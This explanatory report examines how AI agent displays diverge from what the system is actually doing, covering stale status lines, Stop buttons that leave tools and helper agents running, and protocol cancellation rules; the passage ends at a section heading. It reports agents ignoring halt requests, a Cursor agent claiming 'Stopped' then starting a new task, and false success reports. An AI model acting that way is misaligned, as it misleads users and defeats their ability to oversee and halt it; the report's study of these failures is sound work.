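# When the screen and the AI system disagree: mismatches between what users see and what the system is doing

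## How an AI product produces what appears on the screen

AI agents are software products that carry out tasks for people, such as sorting mail, changing files or looking things up on the web. Each one joins a language model, which can only produce text, to an ordinary program that acts on that text. The user sees their work only through a display, which includes the reply, status lines, lists of steps, notices, buttons and sometimes a sound. Programs build that display from reports sent by several machines. Some reports come late, some never come, and designers leave others out on purpose. People still use the display to decide whether to wait, step in or walk away.

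Suppose someone opens a mail assistant, types "tidy my inbox" and presses Enter. The assistant is hypothetical, but its parts exist in products now in use.

### From the keyboard to the model

The message goes first to the harness, the program around the model that builds the model's requests, runs its tools, stores the conversation and drives the display. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the two in the glossary for its coding agent, where Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The model usually runs on a model provider's servers, and the harness reaches it over the network.

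The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells them to send the full conversation history every time. So when the user types a fourth message, the harness also resends the first three and their replies. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers so the harness doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier text still has to go into the model. OpenAI bills all of that text as input again. In Anthropic's version, a beta feature, a conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

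The harness assembles this text anew each time, so it can differ from the conversation on screen. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's coding agent Codex places before the user's first words: a description of which files and network connections the agent's commands may reach, guidance on when to ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user's settings and other sources, and a note of the current folder. If the user types one line, the model receives it at the end of a much longer text. Claude Code keeps adding text as it works, including what Anthropic calls system reminders, such as a note that a file has changed since the model read it. These reminders can appear inside a message labeled as the user's, even though the user did not send them.

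The harness can also leave text out. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to store the conversation in their own application and select the relevant part for each call. Anthropic's interface also lets developers insert replies that the model never wrote among the real ones. A model may therefore be working from a conversation that never appeared on any screen.

One reason for leaving things out is the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read for one reply. Bolin points out that the model's own output counts toward this limit, and that an agent could exhaust it during a single task. When a conversation outgrows the window, the harness commonly replaces the older part with a summary. Engineers call this compaction. The original messages can stay on screen.

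### From the model to the mail server

The model can read a mailbox only by producing a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a program or use an outside service. Its first reply to "tidy my inbox" is likely to be a tool call to list the 200 newest messages. The harness makes the call, adds the list to the text and sends everything back to the model, which may answer with another tool call. Bolin calls this cycle the agent loop and notes that it could repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model produces a message without a tool call and the harness hands control back to the user. Everything from the user's message to that moment is one turn. Usage varies, even within a company. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* counts each trip round the loop as a turn, so a job of fixing some failing tests takes four turns, while the Claude Code glossary would count it as one.

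Models produce text in small pieces, and a harness can show each piece as it arrives, which is called streaming. According to Bolin, the Codex harness displays fragments of text from the incoming stream and adds finished items from the same stream to the list that becomes the model's next input. The reply then exists in two copies, and only the harness's code keeps them consistent.

The assistant then makes calls that have effects, meaning changes outside the conversation. It moves 40 newsletters to the trash, permanently deletes 15 old ones and emails a mailing list to unsubscribe. Bolin observes that a programming agent's primary output is often the code it leaves on the user's machine, while its closing message signals that the turn is over. Similarly, the inbox assistant's work is in the mail account, and its closing message, "All done", describes that work.

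The three effects differ in how long the assistant could still reverse them. It can move a newsletter back out of the trash. Deletion immediately passes its commit point, the moment after which the tool can no longer reverse an effect by itself. Google's *Method* page for deleting a Gmail message warns that the deletion is immediate and permanent, and recommends the trash instead. Google's server answers a successful deletion with an empty object, so the reply doesn't list what was deleted. A successful reply to a bulk deletion establishes even less, because Google's notes for programmers, in a copy that the Linux distribution Debian publishes, give no guarantee that the messages existed in the first place. If a display turns such a reply into "15 messages deleted", 15 is the number of messages the harness asked to delete.

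An email passes its commit point on someone else's machine, the receiving server. The sending server transmits the text and waits for the reply "250 OK", by which the receiving server accepts responsibility for delivery, under the internet standard reproduced in *Reliable Mail Receipt* (Connected: Internet Encyclopedia). But the receiving server has accepted the message before its reply arrives. *Duplicate Messages and SMTP* (Partridge, 1988) called this interval a synchronization gap, during which the sending server must still assume that the message has not been delivered. The gap often lasted several minutes, because some servers looked up every address on a mailing list before replying. If the connection failed during the gap, the sending server sent the message again and the recipient got two copies.

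Partridge suspected that this was the second most common cause of duplicate mail on the internet. That was one engineer's impression of a much smaller network, but the mechanism has persisted. A later standard, quoted on a mailing list by Hansen (2010), sets a ten-minute wait for the answer and warns that giving up without cause at that stage typically results in several copies being delivered. The same gap exists between a harness and any outside service that acts before it answers.

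For a large inbox, the model may also start helper agents that each do part of the work. One might go through receipts and another through newsletters. According to Anthropic, each helper in Claude Code has its own context window and returns a summary to the main conversation. The main model then writes its closing message having seen only summaries of the helpers' work.

### Five places where something is recorded

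By the time "All done" appears, five places hold some record of the job.

| Place of record | What it holds while the assistant tidies the inbox |
|---|---|
| The text sent to the model | Instructions, the chosen part of the conversation, and the list of messages as it stood when the harness fetched it |
| The run in progress | Requests still waiting for an answer, and tools and helper agents still at work |
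| The outside world | The mail account itself, and any mail that has left it |
| The stored log | The harness's lasting file of messages, tool calls and results, from which it can reopen the conversation |
| The display | What the user can see or hear at that moment |

Engineers deliberately keep some of these separate. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes a hosted service for running agents, has a section titled "The session is not Claude's context window". The session is the log of everything that happened, and because it is separate, it can keep what the harness has dropped from the context window. The Claude Code glossary also distinguishes the transcript, a file on disk, from the on-screen view of the same conversation.

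None of the five is enough to answer every question. The mail account is the definitive record of what happened to the mail, but it doesn't show what the user asked for, which has to be found in the log or on the display. Whether anything is still happening depends on the run in progress. What the assistant does next depends heavily on the text the model reads, even when that text is badly out of step with the other four.

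### Why the records drift apart

Delay is the simplest cause. Suppose the harness fetches the list of messages at nine o'clock, and five minutes later the user answers three of them on a phone. The list in the model's text was accurate at nine but is now out of date. Claude Code handles this problem for files by reminding the model when they have changed. A mail assistant needs an equivalent reminder, or it will keep sorting the inbox as it was at nine.

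When a message gets lost, two records can contradict each other. If the "250 OK" never arrives, the mailing list has the unsubscribe request, but the log and the display both show it as failed. Reports on their way to the display can also get lost, and it is then hard to tell why nothing arrived. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted service, engineers could watch a stuck agent only through its stream of events, where a bug in the harness, a dropped packet and a dead container (the closed-off environment in which the agent ran) all looked the same. To find the cause, someone had to open a command line inside the container, which often held user data as well, so in practice the engineers could hardly debug it. A user looking at a status line that has stopped changing has less information than they had.

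In Anthropic's kit for building agents, tools that only read can run in parallel and finish in any order. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a display error that can follow. If the harness matches results to steps by order instead of by identifier, and the second call finishes first, the display marks the wrong step as finished. "Searching receipts" gets its tick while that search is still running, even if the log has both results in the right place. Joshi's catalogue comes from building one desktop harness and trying ten others by hand, so it is good evidence of how harnesses go wrong but poor evidence of how often.

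A crash can leave the memory, log and screen inconsistent with one another. Suppose the harness moves the 40 newsletters to the trash but crashes before it records the result. After the restart, the run in progress is gone, the log contains a call with no outcome, and the newsletters are in the trash. Joshi's rule is to log each call that changes something before the tool starts, and each result before the user sees it. A call without a result then gets the entry "outcome unknown", with an instruction to check before repeating it. This worked in all three deliberate crashes of Joshi's own harness, though someone still has to check the mailbox to find out what happened. Joshi also saw other harnesses in which the tool's own process survived the crash and finished the job after the log had recorded it as interrupted.

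Summaries inevitably leave things out. Suppose a user writes "keep anything from my landlord" early in the conversation. The line stays on screen and in the log, but Anthropic warns that instructions that appear only in the conversation may not survive compaction. If this one is lost, the model sorts the mail without it. Summarizing a helper's work for the display also loses information. In one of Joshi's cases, the display shows "Task failed" and "0 agents completed", while the actual cause is in a saved report that the user has no reason to open.

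Other differences are deliberate design choices. Anthropic's kit lets the builder of a product show only the final result, each step with its tool calls, or the text live as the model produces it. Three products could therefore run the same job on the same mailbox and look completely different. In the harness designs that Joshi compares, some notices go to the log and never reach the user. Leaving out detail is sensible, since most people do not want to read 200 lines about routine email. But a user who sees only a spinner and then "All done" cannot tell whether the assistant read the emails or deleted them.

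No product could put the contents of all five places on the screen, and nobody would read them if it did. A status line that trails the run by half a second does no harm, but one that still reads "Reviewing your messages" after 15 of them have passed their commit point leaves the user believing there is still time to object. The question is which of these differences matter to someone who is supposed to supervise the system with little besides the display.

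## What counts as a mismatch, and what does not

A definition of mismatch must separate harmless lag from lag that deprives the user of a chance to object. It must also exclude AI product complaints unrelated to the display.

### Faithful, stale, false and incomplete displays

Write S(t) for the system state at time t: the text the model will read next, the work in progress and the effects already made. A display shows some summary of that state, f. For a counter labeled "In trash", f takes the whole state and returns one number. Let b be the staleness bound, the greatest age that displayed information may have before the product must mark it as out of date. The display D is faithful at time t if

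D(t) = f(S(t′)) for some t′ with t − b ≤ t′ ≤ t.

A faithful screen shows what was true at some moment recent enough to rely on. Suppose the allowed delay, b, is two seconds and the inbox assistant is moving newsletters to the trash. A counter that reads 38 is faithful if the trash held 38 newsletters one second ago, even if it now holds 40.

The display is stale if it matches no state the system was in during that window but does match an earlier one. It is false if it matches no state the system has ever been in.

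A display can also mislead by being incomplete, when f omits something that the display implies is included. Suppose a panel headed "Activity" lists every message the assistant moved but none of those it deleted. Each line is true and current, but a user who sees no deletions will conclude that there were none. Refreshing the panel more often would not help, because f leaves deletions out. Deciding what a display implies takes some judgment, and the standard has to be how an ordinary user would read it. Otherwise a company could defend a false "All done" by saying it meant only that the loop had ended.

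How stale a screen is depends on how long ago the system last matched it, so a screen last redrawn an hour ago is still accurate if nothing has changed since. A time stamp also helps, because a count labeled "Inbox as of 9:00" stays true even after the inbox changes. But figures that were each correct when read can still give a false total. Suppose the harness reads the inbox count just before it moves 40 newsletters to the trash, and reads the trash count just after. The screen then shows 200 messages in the inbox and 40 in the trash, although the mailbox only ever held 200. If users are likely to add the figures up, the harness has to take them from the same moment.

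All three faults occur in AI products. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public bug reports about three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In a stale case, a resumed Codex task displayed an old turn as the latest one, although the saved transcript contained finished later work. This happened because the code that read the records could not decode a usage figure stored as a decimal, 82.0. In a false case, one part of Codex reported an error for a change that another part had already completed, and the retry duplicated the work. In an incomplete case, users had chosen full access and "never ask for approval", but Codex still blocked deletions they had authorized because a per-task policy, not shown on the screen, overrode those settings. Yan picked well-documented cases and coded them alone, so the sample cannot be used to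 estimate how often these faults occur.

### Three Mile Island and the Therac-25

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water from the reactor core escaped through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was closed and did not heed indications to the contrary, and the leak continued for more than two hours. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary 28 Mar 79* lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the root causes and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

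The light was accurate all morning if it indicated only that the signal had been sent. But operators took it to show the valve's position, and on that reading it was false. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier. A display can be accurate for months because the system happens to work as expected. This light was right as long as the valve responded to the signal, so nothing exposed the fault until the valve stuck again.

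The same control room had other faults. The alarm printer ran more than an hour behind events, and several instruments went off their scales, so they showed the same reading for every value past the end of the dial. The President's Commission did not blame the displays alone. The operators also cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had not, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

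In one of the bug reports that Yan studied, a listing, like the light, showed an instruction rather than its result. A developer wrote rules forbidding Gemini CLI to delete branches, the parallel lines of work in a code project. The program listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice anyway, because the program had loaded the rules but did not apply them to the commands the agent ran.

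The display on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, could show a correction that the machine had not applied. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a treatment in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed Return through the other fields. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready", and she started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading of 6 dose units delivered out of the 202 requested. She took this for one of the machine's frequent pauses and pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescription of 180. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after his treatment, the same operator made the same correction for another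 patient, who also died.

The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software checked for edits only during the first step. A correction typed later in those eight seconds reached the screen and the routine that positioned the turntable. But the routine that set the beam's other operating values had already read the old mode and did not check it again, so the machine fired with some settings for electrons and others for X-rays. The display was false because the machine had never been in the state shown, and waiting would not have brought it there.

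The word "verified" had also lost much of its meaning. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the same article, the machine compared the values staff had set by hand in the treatment room with those typed at the console, and displayed the word if they matched. After operators complained that the typing took too long, the manufacturer let them press Return to copy the treatment-room values instead, so the copied values always matched.

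### Correct displays that people misread

In the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied cockpit automation at Ohio State University, had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission. When they had to abort a takeoff, 65% of the pilots did not realize that the automatic throttle was controlling engine thrust. Only four managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them followed the procedure without understanding it. Later in the flight a guidance signal failed and its indicator disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the instrument.

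Sarter and Woods attributed most of this to poor mode awareness, with pilots losing track of which of its many modes the automation was in. An aircraft could change modes without a direct command, or because a familiar command had an unfamiliar result. Before the 1990 crash at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. That put the aircraft into a descent with the engines idling, which the crew discovered ten seconds before impact.

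Most mode confusion is not a mismatch under this definition, because the cockpit did indicate the active mode. The designers can still be at fault. One cockpit used the same display for a descent rate of 2,500 feet a minute and a descent angle of 2.5 degrees, with almost identical digits, so the pilot had to check which one was meant. But mode confusion calls for fewer modes, plainer indications or better training, whereas a mismatch such as a false valve light calls for a sensor on the valve.

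Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who also worked on cockpit automation, developed a way for a computer to check whether a display shows what it must. They draw the machine as a diagram of states joined by arrows, and a second, simpler diagram containing only what the user can learn from the display and the manual. They then decide which conditions matter for the user's task. The interface is adequate if the user can always tell which of those conditions the machine is in, and which one it will be in after the next action.

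In this example, an inbox assistant fetches two batches of messages and then permanently deletes some. The user can press Stop, which for simplicity takes effect at once.

```
Start --> Fetch A --> Fetch B --> Delete ------> Finished
             |           |           |
            Stop        Stop        Stop
             |           |           |
             v           v           v
         Untouched   Untouched   Partly deleted
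```

Suppose the display reads "Working" in the first three states after Start. The user wants to know whether pressing Stop will leave the mailbox untouched, but "Working" is compatible with both answers. If the user's own diagram has a single arrow from "Working" to "Untouched", the interface fails, because following the two diagrams side by side eventually reaches a point where the user believes the mailbox is untouched when it is partly deleted.

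If the display instead reads "Collecting" during both fetches and "Deleting" during the deletion, each label corresponds to one result of pressing Stop, and the interface is adequate for this task. It still hides the difference between Fetch A and Fetch B, but this simplification is harmless because Stop has the same result in both.

Degani and Heymann's check also finds actions that the machine accepts but the interface does not show, and actions that the interface offers but the machine will not perform, such as an Undo button after a permanent deletion. In its basic form, the check assumes that the display changes at the same instant as the machine. If "Collecting" stays up for two seconds after deletion starts, a user can press Stop believing that nothing has been deleted and still lose messages. The check tests f, and b needs a separate test.

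### When the model is the one that is wrong

Suppose the assistant deletes 15 messages and the model then writes "I deleted nothing". The screen accurately shows what the model wrote, but the statement is false, and the user may be no better off than with a broken status line. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users currently have to rely on the agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, or inspect the record of its steps themselves. A false statement is still worth distinguishing from a display error, because fixing the display cannot make the statement true.

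A model's error becomes a mismatch when the product repeats it in its own interface, for instance as a green tick or a "Completed" label. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, and found that 13 decide whether to continue or stop based on a signal from the model. The coding agent OpenHands sets its status to FINISHED whenever the model replies with text and no tool call. Its code defines FINISHED as having completed the task, and has a separate status, STUCK, for runs that cannot proceed. If the model sends a text-only reply halfway through a task, the run is therefore recorded as finished.

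Models vary in how accurately they report their own progress. Wang and colleagues had models end each message to a simulated telecom customer with a tag naming the stage of the task, and compared the tags with the actual state of the test environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90% of the time before acting and 87% to 89% of the time after finishing, but less than 12% of the time in between. Most of their mid-task errors named a stage the task had already passed. Once the researchers disregarded a formatting fault, GPT-6 Astra was right every time mid-task but only 48% of the time at completion, when its errors all described finished work as unfinished. The tags were an artificial addition, so these rates may not hold for ordinary replies, but they are a reason not to base a status line solely on what the model reports.

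Sometimes the false statement originates in the software the model is using. A command-line program returns a number when it ends, and 0 conventionally means success. If the harness has closed the channel a program uses to ask for confirmation, the program may skip the job and still return 0. *RECEIPT* (2026) found this in 18 of 156 runs of programs that ask for confirmation. When the researchers' harness gave the models the program's actual state, false claims of success across five models fell from 34 to 9. The models had not changed, which suggests that deployers can prevent a good share of what looks like dishonesty.

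The model's information can also go out of date while the user's is still correct. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traced 88 of 335 failures to agents that planned from an outdated picture of the screen. This is a fault within the system state, and it becomes a mismatch for the user only if the product then reports a missed click as a success.

It is also not a mismatch if a model cannot explain why it deleted a message. The definition covers what the system has read, is doing and has done, not why it acted, and a display that shows no reasons cannot be wrong about them.

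### Four hard cases

A collapsed list that the user can open is usually an honest simplification. The heading "12 steps" is true and signals that there is more to see. The heading "Read 12 files" is misleading if one of the twelve steps deleted something, even though the user can open the list, because it gives them no reason to look.

Many progress bars are based on a guess. If the product labels the guess as an estimate, as in "about five minutes left", the display only has to match the program's current estimate, so it is faithful even when the job takes ten minutes. Most users read a bar as the share of the work done, so a bar that a timer has moved to 80% is false when the assistant has handled only 20 of 200 messages.

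Some interfaces show success before the server confirms it. A mail program may display "Sent" as soon as the user clicks, then remove it if the server refuses the message. The system has not yet reached a state in which the message is sent, so the display is false, if only for a fraction of a second. The staleness bound does not cover this case, because it allows a display to show an earlier state but not one the system has yet to reach. For a star on a message, this hardly matters, and the interface feels faster. For an email that nobody can recall, "Sending" is better because it is accurate and just as quick to show.

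The label "Thinking" means less than it seems to, but it does mean that something is happening. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report their condition, distinguishes liveness (the process is running) from progress (its work is advancing). A program can keep sending "still alive" signals from one thread while its main loop is blocked in another, so a "Thinking" label driven by those signals could stay up indefinitely. The proposal adds a counter that rises as the work advances. A label tied to that counter would be faithful as long as the last increase was recent. When the harness has received nothing, the faithful display is something like "No response for 40 seconds".

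### Is it only a matter of degree?

Someone could object that every display is an abstraction, that f and b are both choices, and that a strict enough critic could call any screen incomplete. On this view, a mismatch is just a display with less detail than someone wanted.

The objection is right that the definition doesn't choose f and b, but the user's decisions can. Someone supervising an agent decides whether to wait, stop it, allow an action, try again or walk away. The display may merge states that call for the same decision, as with Fetch A and Fetch B, but it must distinguish states that call for different ones. The staleness bound also follows from the user's decisions. Suppose an assistant announces a deletion and waits ten seconds before carrying it out. A notice that may be up to two seconds late leaves the user at least eight seconds to object, while one that may be ten seconds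 late can leave none. Whether to show more detail than these decisions require is a matter of taste.

One of Yan's episodes illustrates the test. After two restarts, a Codex user found that the newer conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint had come back with a Continue button. The user did not press it because it might repeat a step that had already had real effects. Many other details could have been missing from the screen without harm, but the user needed to know whether that step had already run to make the right decision.

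The test can give the wrong answer if the designer has the wrong user in mind or considers too few decisions. Someone with a good backup may not care whether the assistant is collecting or deleting, so the designer has to choose a typical user and will sometimes choose wrongly. A company that checks only whether people know when to press Stop could approve the Codex message that reported an error after a change had succeeded, because that message misled people about whether to try again, which the company didn't check.

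## What keeps running after the user presses Stop

People press Stop when an agent is doing the wrong thing. In the logs of one person's use of a harness, Joshi counted 40 turns that the person stopped and 320 that finished. Pressing the button sends a message from the screen to the harness, which passes it to the model's host and to every running tool and helper agent. The message can arrive late, get lost or reach a machine that cannot act on it. The screen registers the press first, so it can show "Stopped" before anything else has changed.

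### One Stop press on a timeline

Suppose the inbox assistant has just asked the mail service to permanently delete 15 messages, and a helper agent is sorting receipts, when the user presses Stop. The times in this example are invented.

| Time after the press | What happens | What is still going on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The user presses Stop; the delete request left the harness 100 ms ago | Everything |
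| 20 ms | The screen shows "Stopped" and draws no more text | Everything except the drawing |
| 80 ms | The harness receives the stop and starts no new tool calls | The deletion and the helper |
| 400 ms | A cancel message reaches the tool's server, which has already passed the delete request to the mail service | The deletion and the helper |
| 1,100 ms | The mail service deletes the 15 messages | The helper |
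| 6,000 ms | The helper finishes its current step and ends | Nothing |

The screen shows "Stopped" at 20 ms, but work continues for almost six more seconds. The 15 messages are deleted 1,080 ms after "Stopped" appears, and the user who read it still believes they are safe even once nothing is running. The deletion is a late effect, meaning an effect that happens after the screen has reported the work as stopped.

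A faster signal helps only if it reaches a machine that can still prevent the effect. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, a system for containing faults among cooperating agents, put the timing condition into a formula. A control command counts as timely only if

now + β + L < d,

where L is the expected delay before the command takes effect, β is a safety margin and d is the earliest moment at which the harm can happen. With their default values of 400 ms for L and 50 ms for β, a command would beat a deletion due at 1,100 ms. In their main test runs, though, the slowest 1% of commands to the busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or longer, and by then the messages would be gone. The timeline also shows a cancel that arrives in time and still fails, because the tool's server has no way to call back a request it has passed on.

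### The connection to the model

When new text stops appearing in the window, "Stopped" describes only the display. What happens next depends on where the harness runs. A harness on the user's own computer can close its connection to the model's host. If the harness runs on a company's server, closing the browser tab only disconnects the browser from the harness, which may continue the job.

Many products reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several hosts. One gateway, OpenRouter, lists 24 providers that stop processing and billing immediately when a streaming connection closes, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It lists another 24 that don't, including Google, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock. With those, the model finishes its reply and the customer pays for all of it. The same happens with every non-streaming request, regardless of provider. Bedrock also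 hosts Claude models, so whether the same model stops may depend on which provider the product uses.

If the model keeps generating a reply after the user presses Stop, the extra text wastes money but can't delete any mail, because a tool call does nothing until the harness runs it. "Stopped" is true here only if the model's host has stopped generating text. The harness usually can't confirm this because it has just closed the connection that would carry the confirmation. It can guarantee that it won't act on anything more from that reply, which is what matters for the mailbox.

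### Tools that finish anyway

In a test Joshi reported in November 2026, the harness started a 30-second command and Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds later. In all three runs, the result "aborted before completion" came back at once, but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The harness waited for it to finish, then exited after about 30 seconds with the code for success. In a single trial where Joshi interrupted the model in the middle of a reply instead, the run ended immediately.

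The test covered only one harness, Joshi's own, in a mode that runs a single job without a window. But the false report was clearly avoidable, because the harness was still waiting for the command and could have shown "finishing" instead of "aborted". The false report also misinforms the model, which may then repeat a step that has already taken effect. In one run, a time limit produced the same fault. The harness reported that a command had "timed out after 3s", but the command finished and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

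To end a command, a harness has to kill the command's process and any processes it started. If the harness only stops waiting, the work continues. Some tools run on a separate thread inside the harness's own process. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) confirmed that, in current agent frameworks, a cancelled run of such a tool can still take effect after the caller has seen the cancellation. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that can separately cancel a turn, a tool call or a background helper, but it sends its cancel signal only to tools that support one.

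"Stopped" is true of tools only if every process has exited and every request to an outside service has a known outcome. In 15 of 88 runs of Joshi's harness, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the harness exited, even though no one had pressed Stop.

### Helper agents

Stopping one agent does not stop others that are already working from its output. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart-home system where a planning agent wrote a schedule containing a faulty entry and an assistant read the schedule. When the system blocked the planner's output 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users, the assistant still sent 13 wrong commands to a lamp in each run, the same number as when the system did nothing. Shutting down the whole team protected the lamp but also ended the assistant's useful work.

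The trigger was an alert about bad data, but a person pressing Stop faces the same problem. Of the 76 lamp commands and other effects that could still have been prevented when the alert came, only one was in a queue. The other 75 would come from steps that agents had not yet taken, so clearing the queue would not have prevented them. "Stopped" is true of helpers only when each one has ended, along with any commands it started.

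### What the standards require of the receiving side

Once work has moved to another company's server, the harness can only send a request to stop it. Technical standards set rules for the server's response, using "must" for an absolute requirement, "should" for one that allows exceptions with good reason, and "may" for an option.

The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting AI products to outside tools. Under the July 2026 text of its *Cancellation* page, a server that receives a cancellation notice should stop the work and send no response, but it may ignore the notice if the request cannot be cancelled. The client, here the harness, should ignore any response that arrives afterwards. These rules suit a search that nobody needs any more, but they work badly for a deletion. If the messages are already gone, the harness should disregard any reply confirming the deletion,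 so it has to inspect the mailbox to find out. The page also advises products to show that cancellation has been requested, which is all the client can confirm.

The Model Context Protocol's extension for long-running jobs guarantees even less. The server must acknowledge a cancel request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The job's status may stay at "working" after the acknowledgement and may end as "completed". The client may delete its own record of the job as soon as it sends the request. So if a product shows "Stopped" when the acknowledgement arrives, it has confirmed only that the server received the request.

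The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents. According to its *Prompt Lifecycle* page for version 2, when the user cancels, the agent should stop all model requests and tool calls as soon as possible, and it must report "cancelled" only after it has successfully aborted them. But the editor should mark every unfinished tool call as "cancelled" when it sends the cancellation request, so the screen can show "cancelled" while a call is still running. The editor should also keep accepting updates about those calls, so it can later change "cancelled" to "completed" if, for example, a deletion went through.

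The newest wording of the Agent Client Protocol requires the agent to send the last updates from its foreground work before it reports "cancelled", but lets listed background work continue reporting afterwards. It also makes cancelling individual requests optional, because some programs can do only one thing at a time and cannot react to a cancel request while they are busy.

Slack, the workplace chat service, displays third-party agents but does not run them. Slack (2026) announced a built-in stop button for them in August. When someone clicks it, Slack ends any text streaming into the conversation and notifies the agent developer's app, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*. The app should then stop the remaining work, clean up and confirm to the user that it has stopped. The "Working..." status stays until the app changes it, which is sensible because only the app can tell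 whether the work has ended.

Slack's *Agent sessions* guide says that users see a loading indicator but no Stop button if the developer has not signed up for stop notifications. It also says that the working status expires after an hour unless the app renews it. The session then changes to "active", the status for an agent that is ready for its next prompt. A long job can therefore look finished while it is still running.

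### Reports from Cursor's users

The public forum for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has several accounts of work continuing after the user pressed Stop. These show that users ran into the problem and that staff took it seriously, but not how common it is, because people whose Stop button works have no reason to post.

In February 2026, a user stopped a chat that had used about 20,000 tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers measure usage. *Stopped Chats Continue to Use Tokens and Try to Access Resources* (Hepworth, 2026) reports that the count later reached about 600,000, and that the chat showed attempts to fetch web pages and a request to run a command. Pressing Stop had put the original prompt back in the text box and turned the Stop button back into a submit button, so the user had no button to stop the agent while it kept working.

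A Cursor employee replied that "Stop should fully stop execution, not just reset the UI". The first suggested workaround was to close the chat's tab, and when that failed, to delete the chat. Another user in the thread described a chat that went silent while the agent edited files and ran several commands, until the user quit the program. For about three months, staff had no date for a fix. They then closed the thread, saying recent updates had probably fixed the problem.

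In June a different user complained that the agent had changed files and even committed code after Stop. This time, in *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, a staff member explained that Stop ends the current turn but a command already running may finish, and recommended requiring approval for every command. The user answered that the interface should at least make this behavior "extremely clear". If a chat keeps making model requests after Stop, the company has to repair the stop mechanism, but if a single command finishes because the product allows it to, a better label would remove much of the surprise. Users cannot distinguish the two cases when all they see in both is "Stopped" followed by a changed file.

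### When the model reads "stop" and carries on

The Stop button should act on the harness, whatever the model does. Typing "stop" into the chat only gives the model more text to read, and the model may not read it soon. Joshi notes that some harnesses pass a typed message to the model at the next step, while others hold it until the turn is over. A message held that long arrives too late to interrupt the turn.

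In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a Cursor user describes pressing Stop and also telling the agent to stop. The agent wrote "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and immediately began a new task. The message came from the model, but the model could continue only because the harness kept running its tool calls. An employee called this a critical bug.

A few experiments have tested how models respond to a request to halt. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a harmless server check that took several commands and sent a halt notice after the first or second. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, stopped in none of 40 trials. When the notice was at the end of a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but still ran about 2.5 more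 commands on average, which was most of the remaining job. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the notice in the command output.

A further test used simulated tools and six models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini stopped every time. The other five stopped in a combined 8 of 100 trials, and none, including the comparatively recent Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in more than 5 of its 20 trials.

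These figures are weaker evidence of how models respond to a user's own "stop" than they seem. In the six-model test, the notice came inside a tool's output, and developers have good reason to train models to distrust instructions found there, since an attacker could have planted them. The trials with a message in the conversation are closer to a user typing "stop", but they covered only the two oldest models. A more durable result is that all 120 runs stopped with no further tool calls when Munirathinam had the harness end the loop on seeing the notice. This follows from the design, since the model never got another turn, and it is why a Stop button should work whether or not the model complies.

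People also interrupt to change a task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents partway through 165 tasks with a new requirement, a correction or a withdrawn condition. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, a large Qwen3 model, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large 3, all released in 2025. After a new requirement, Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%.

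Those rates don't separate the difficulty of the full request from the difficulty of adapting to a correction, because the comparison runs never received the full request and so don't show how often each model would have succeeded with it from the start. The models did use the corrections, since success was close to zero for most of them without one. But no trial asked an agent to stop altogether. A user who types "leave my landlord's emails alone" relies on the model to change course while it keeps working, so pressing Stop first is safer.

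### When work should be allowed to finish

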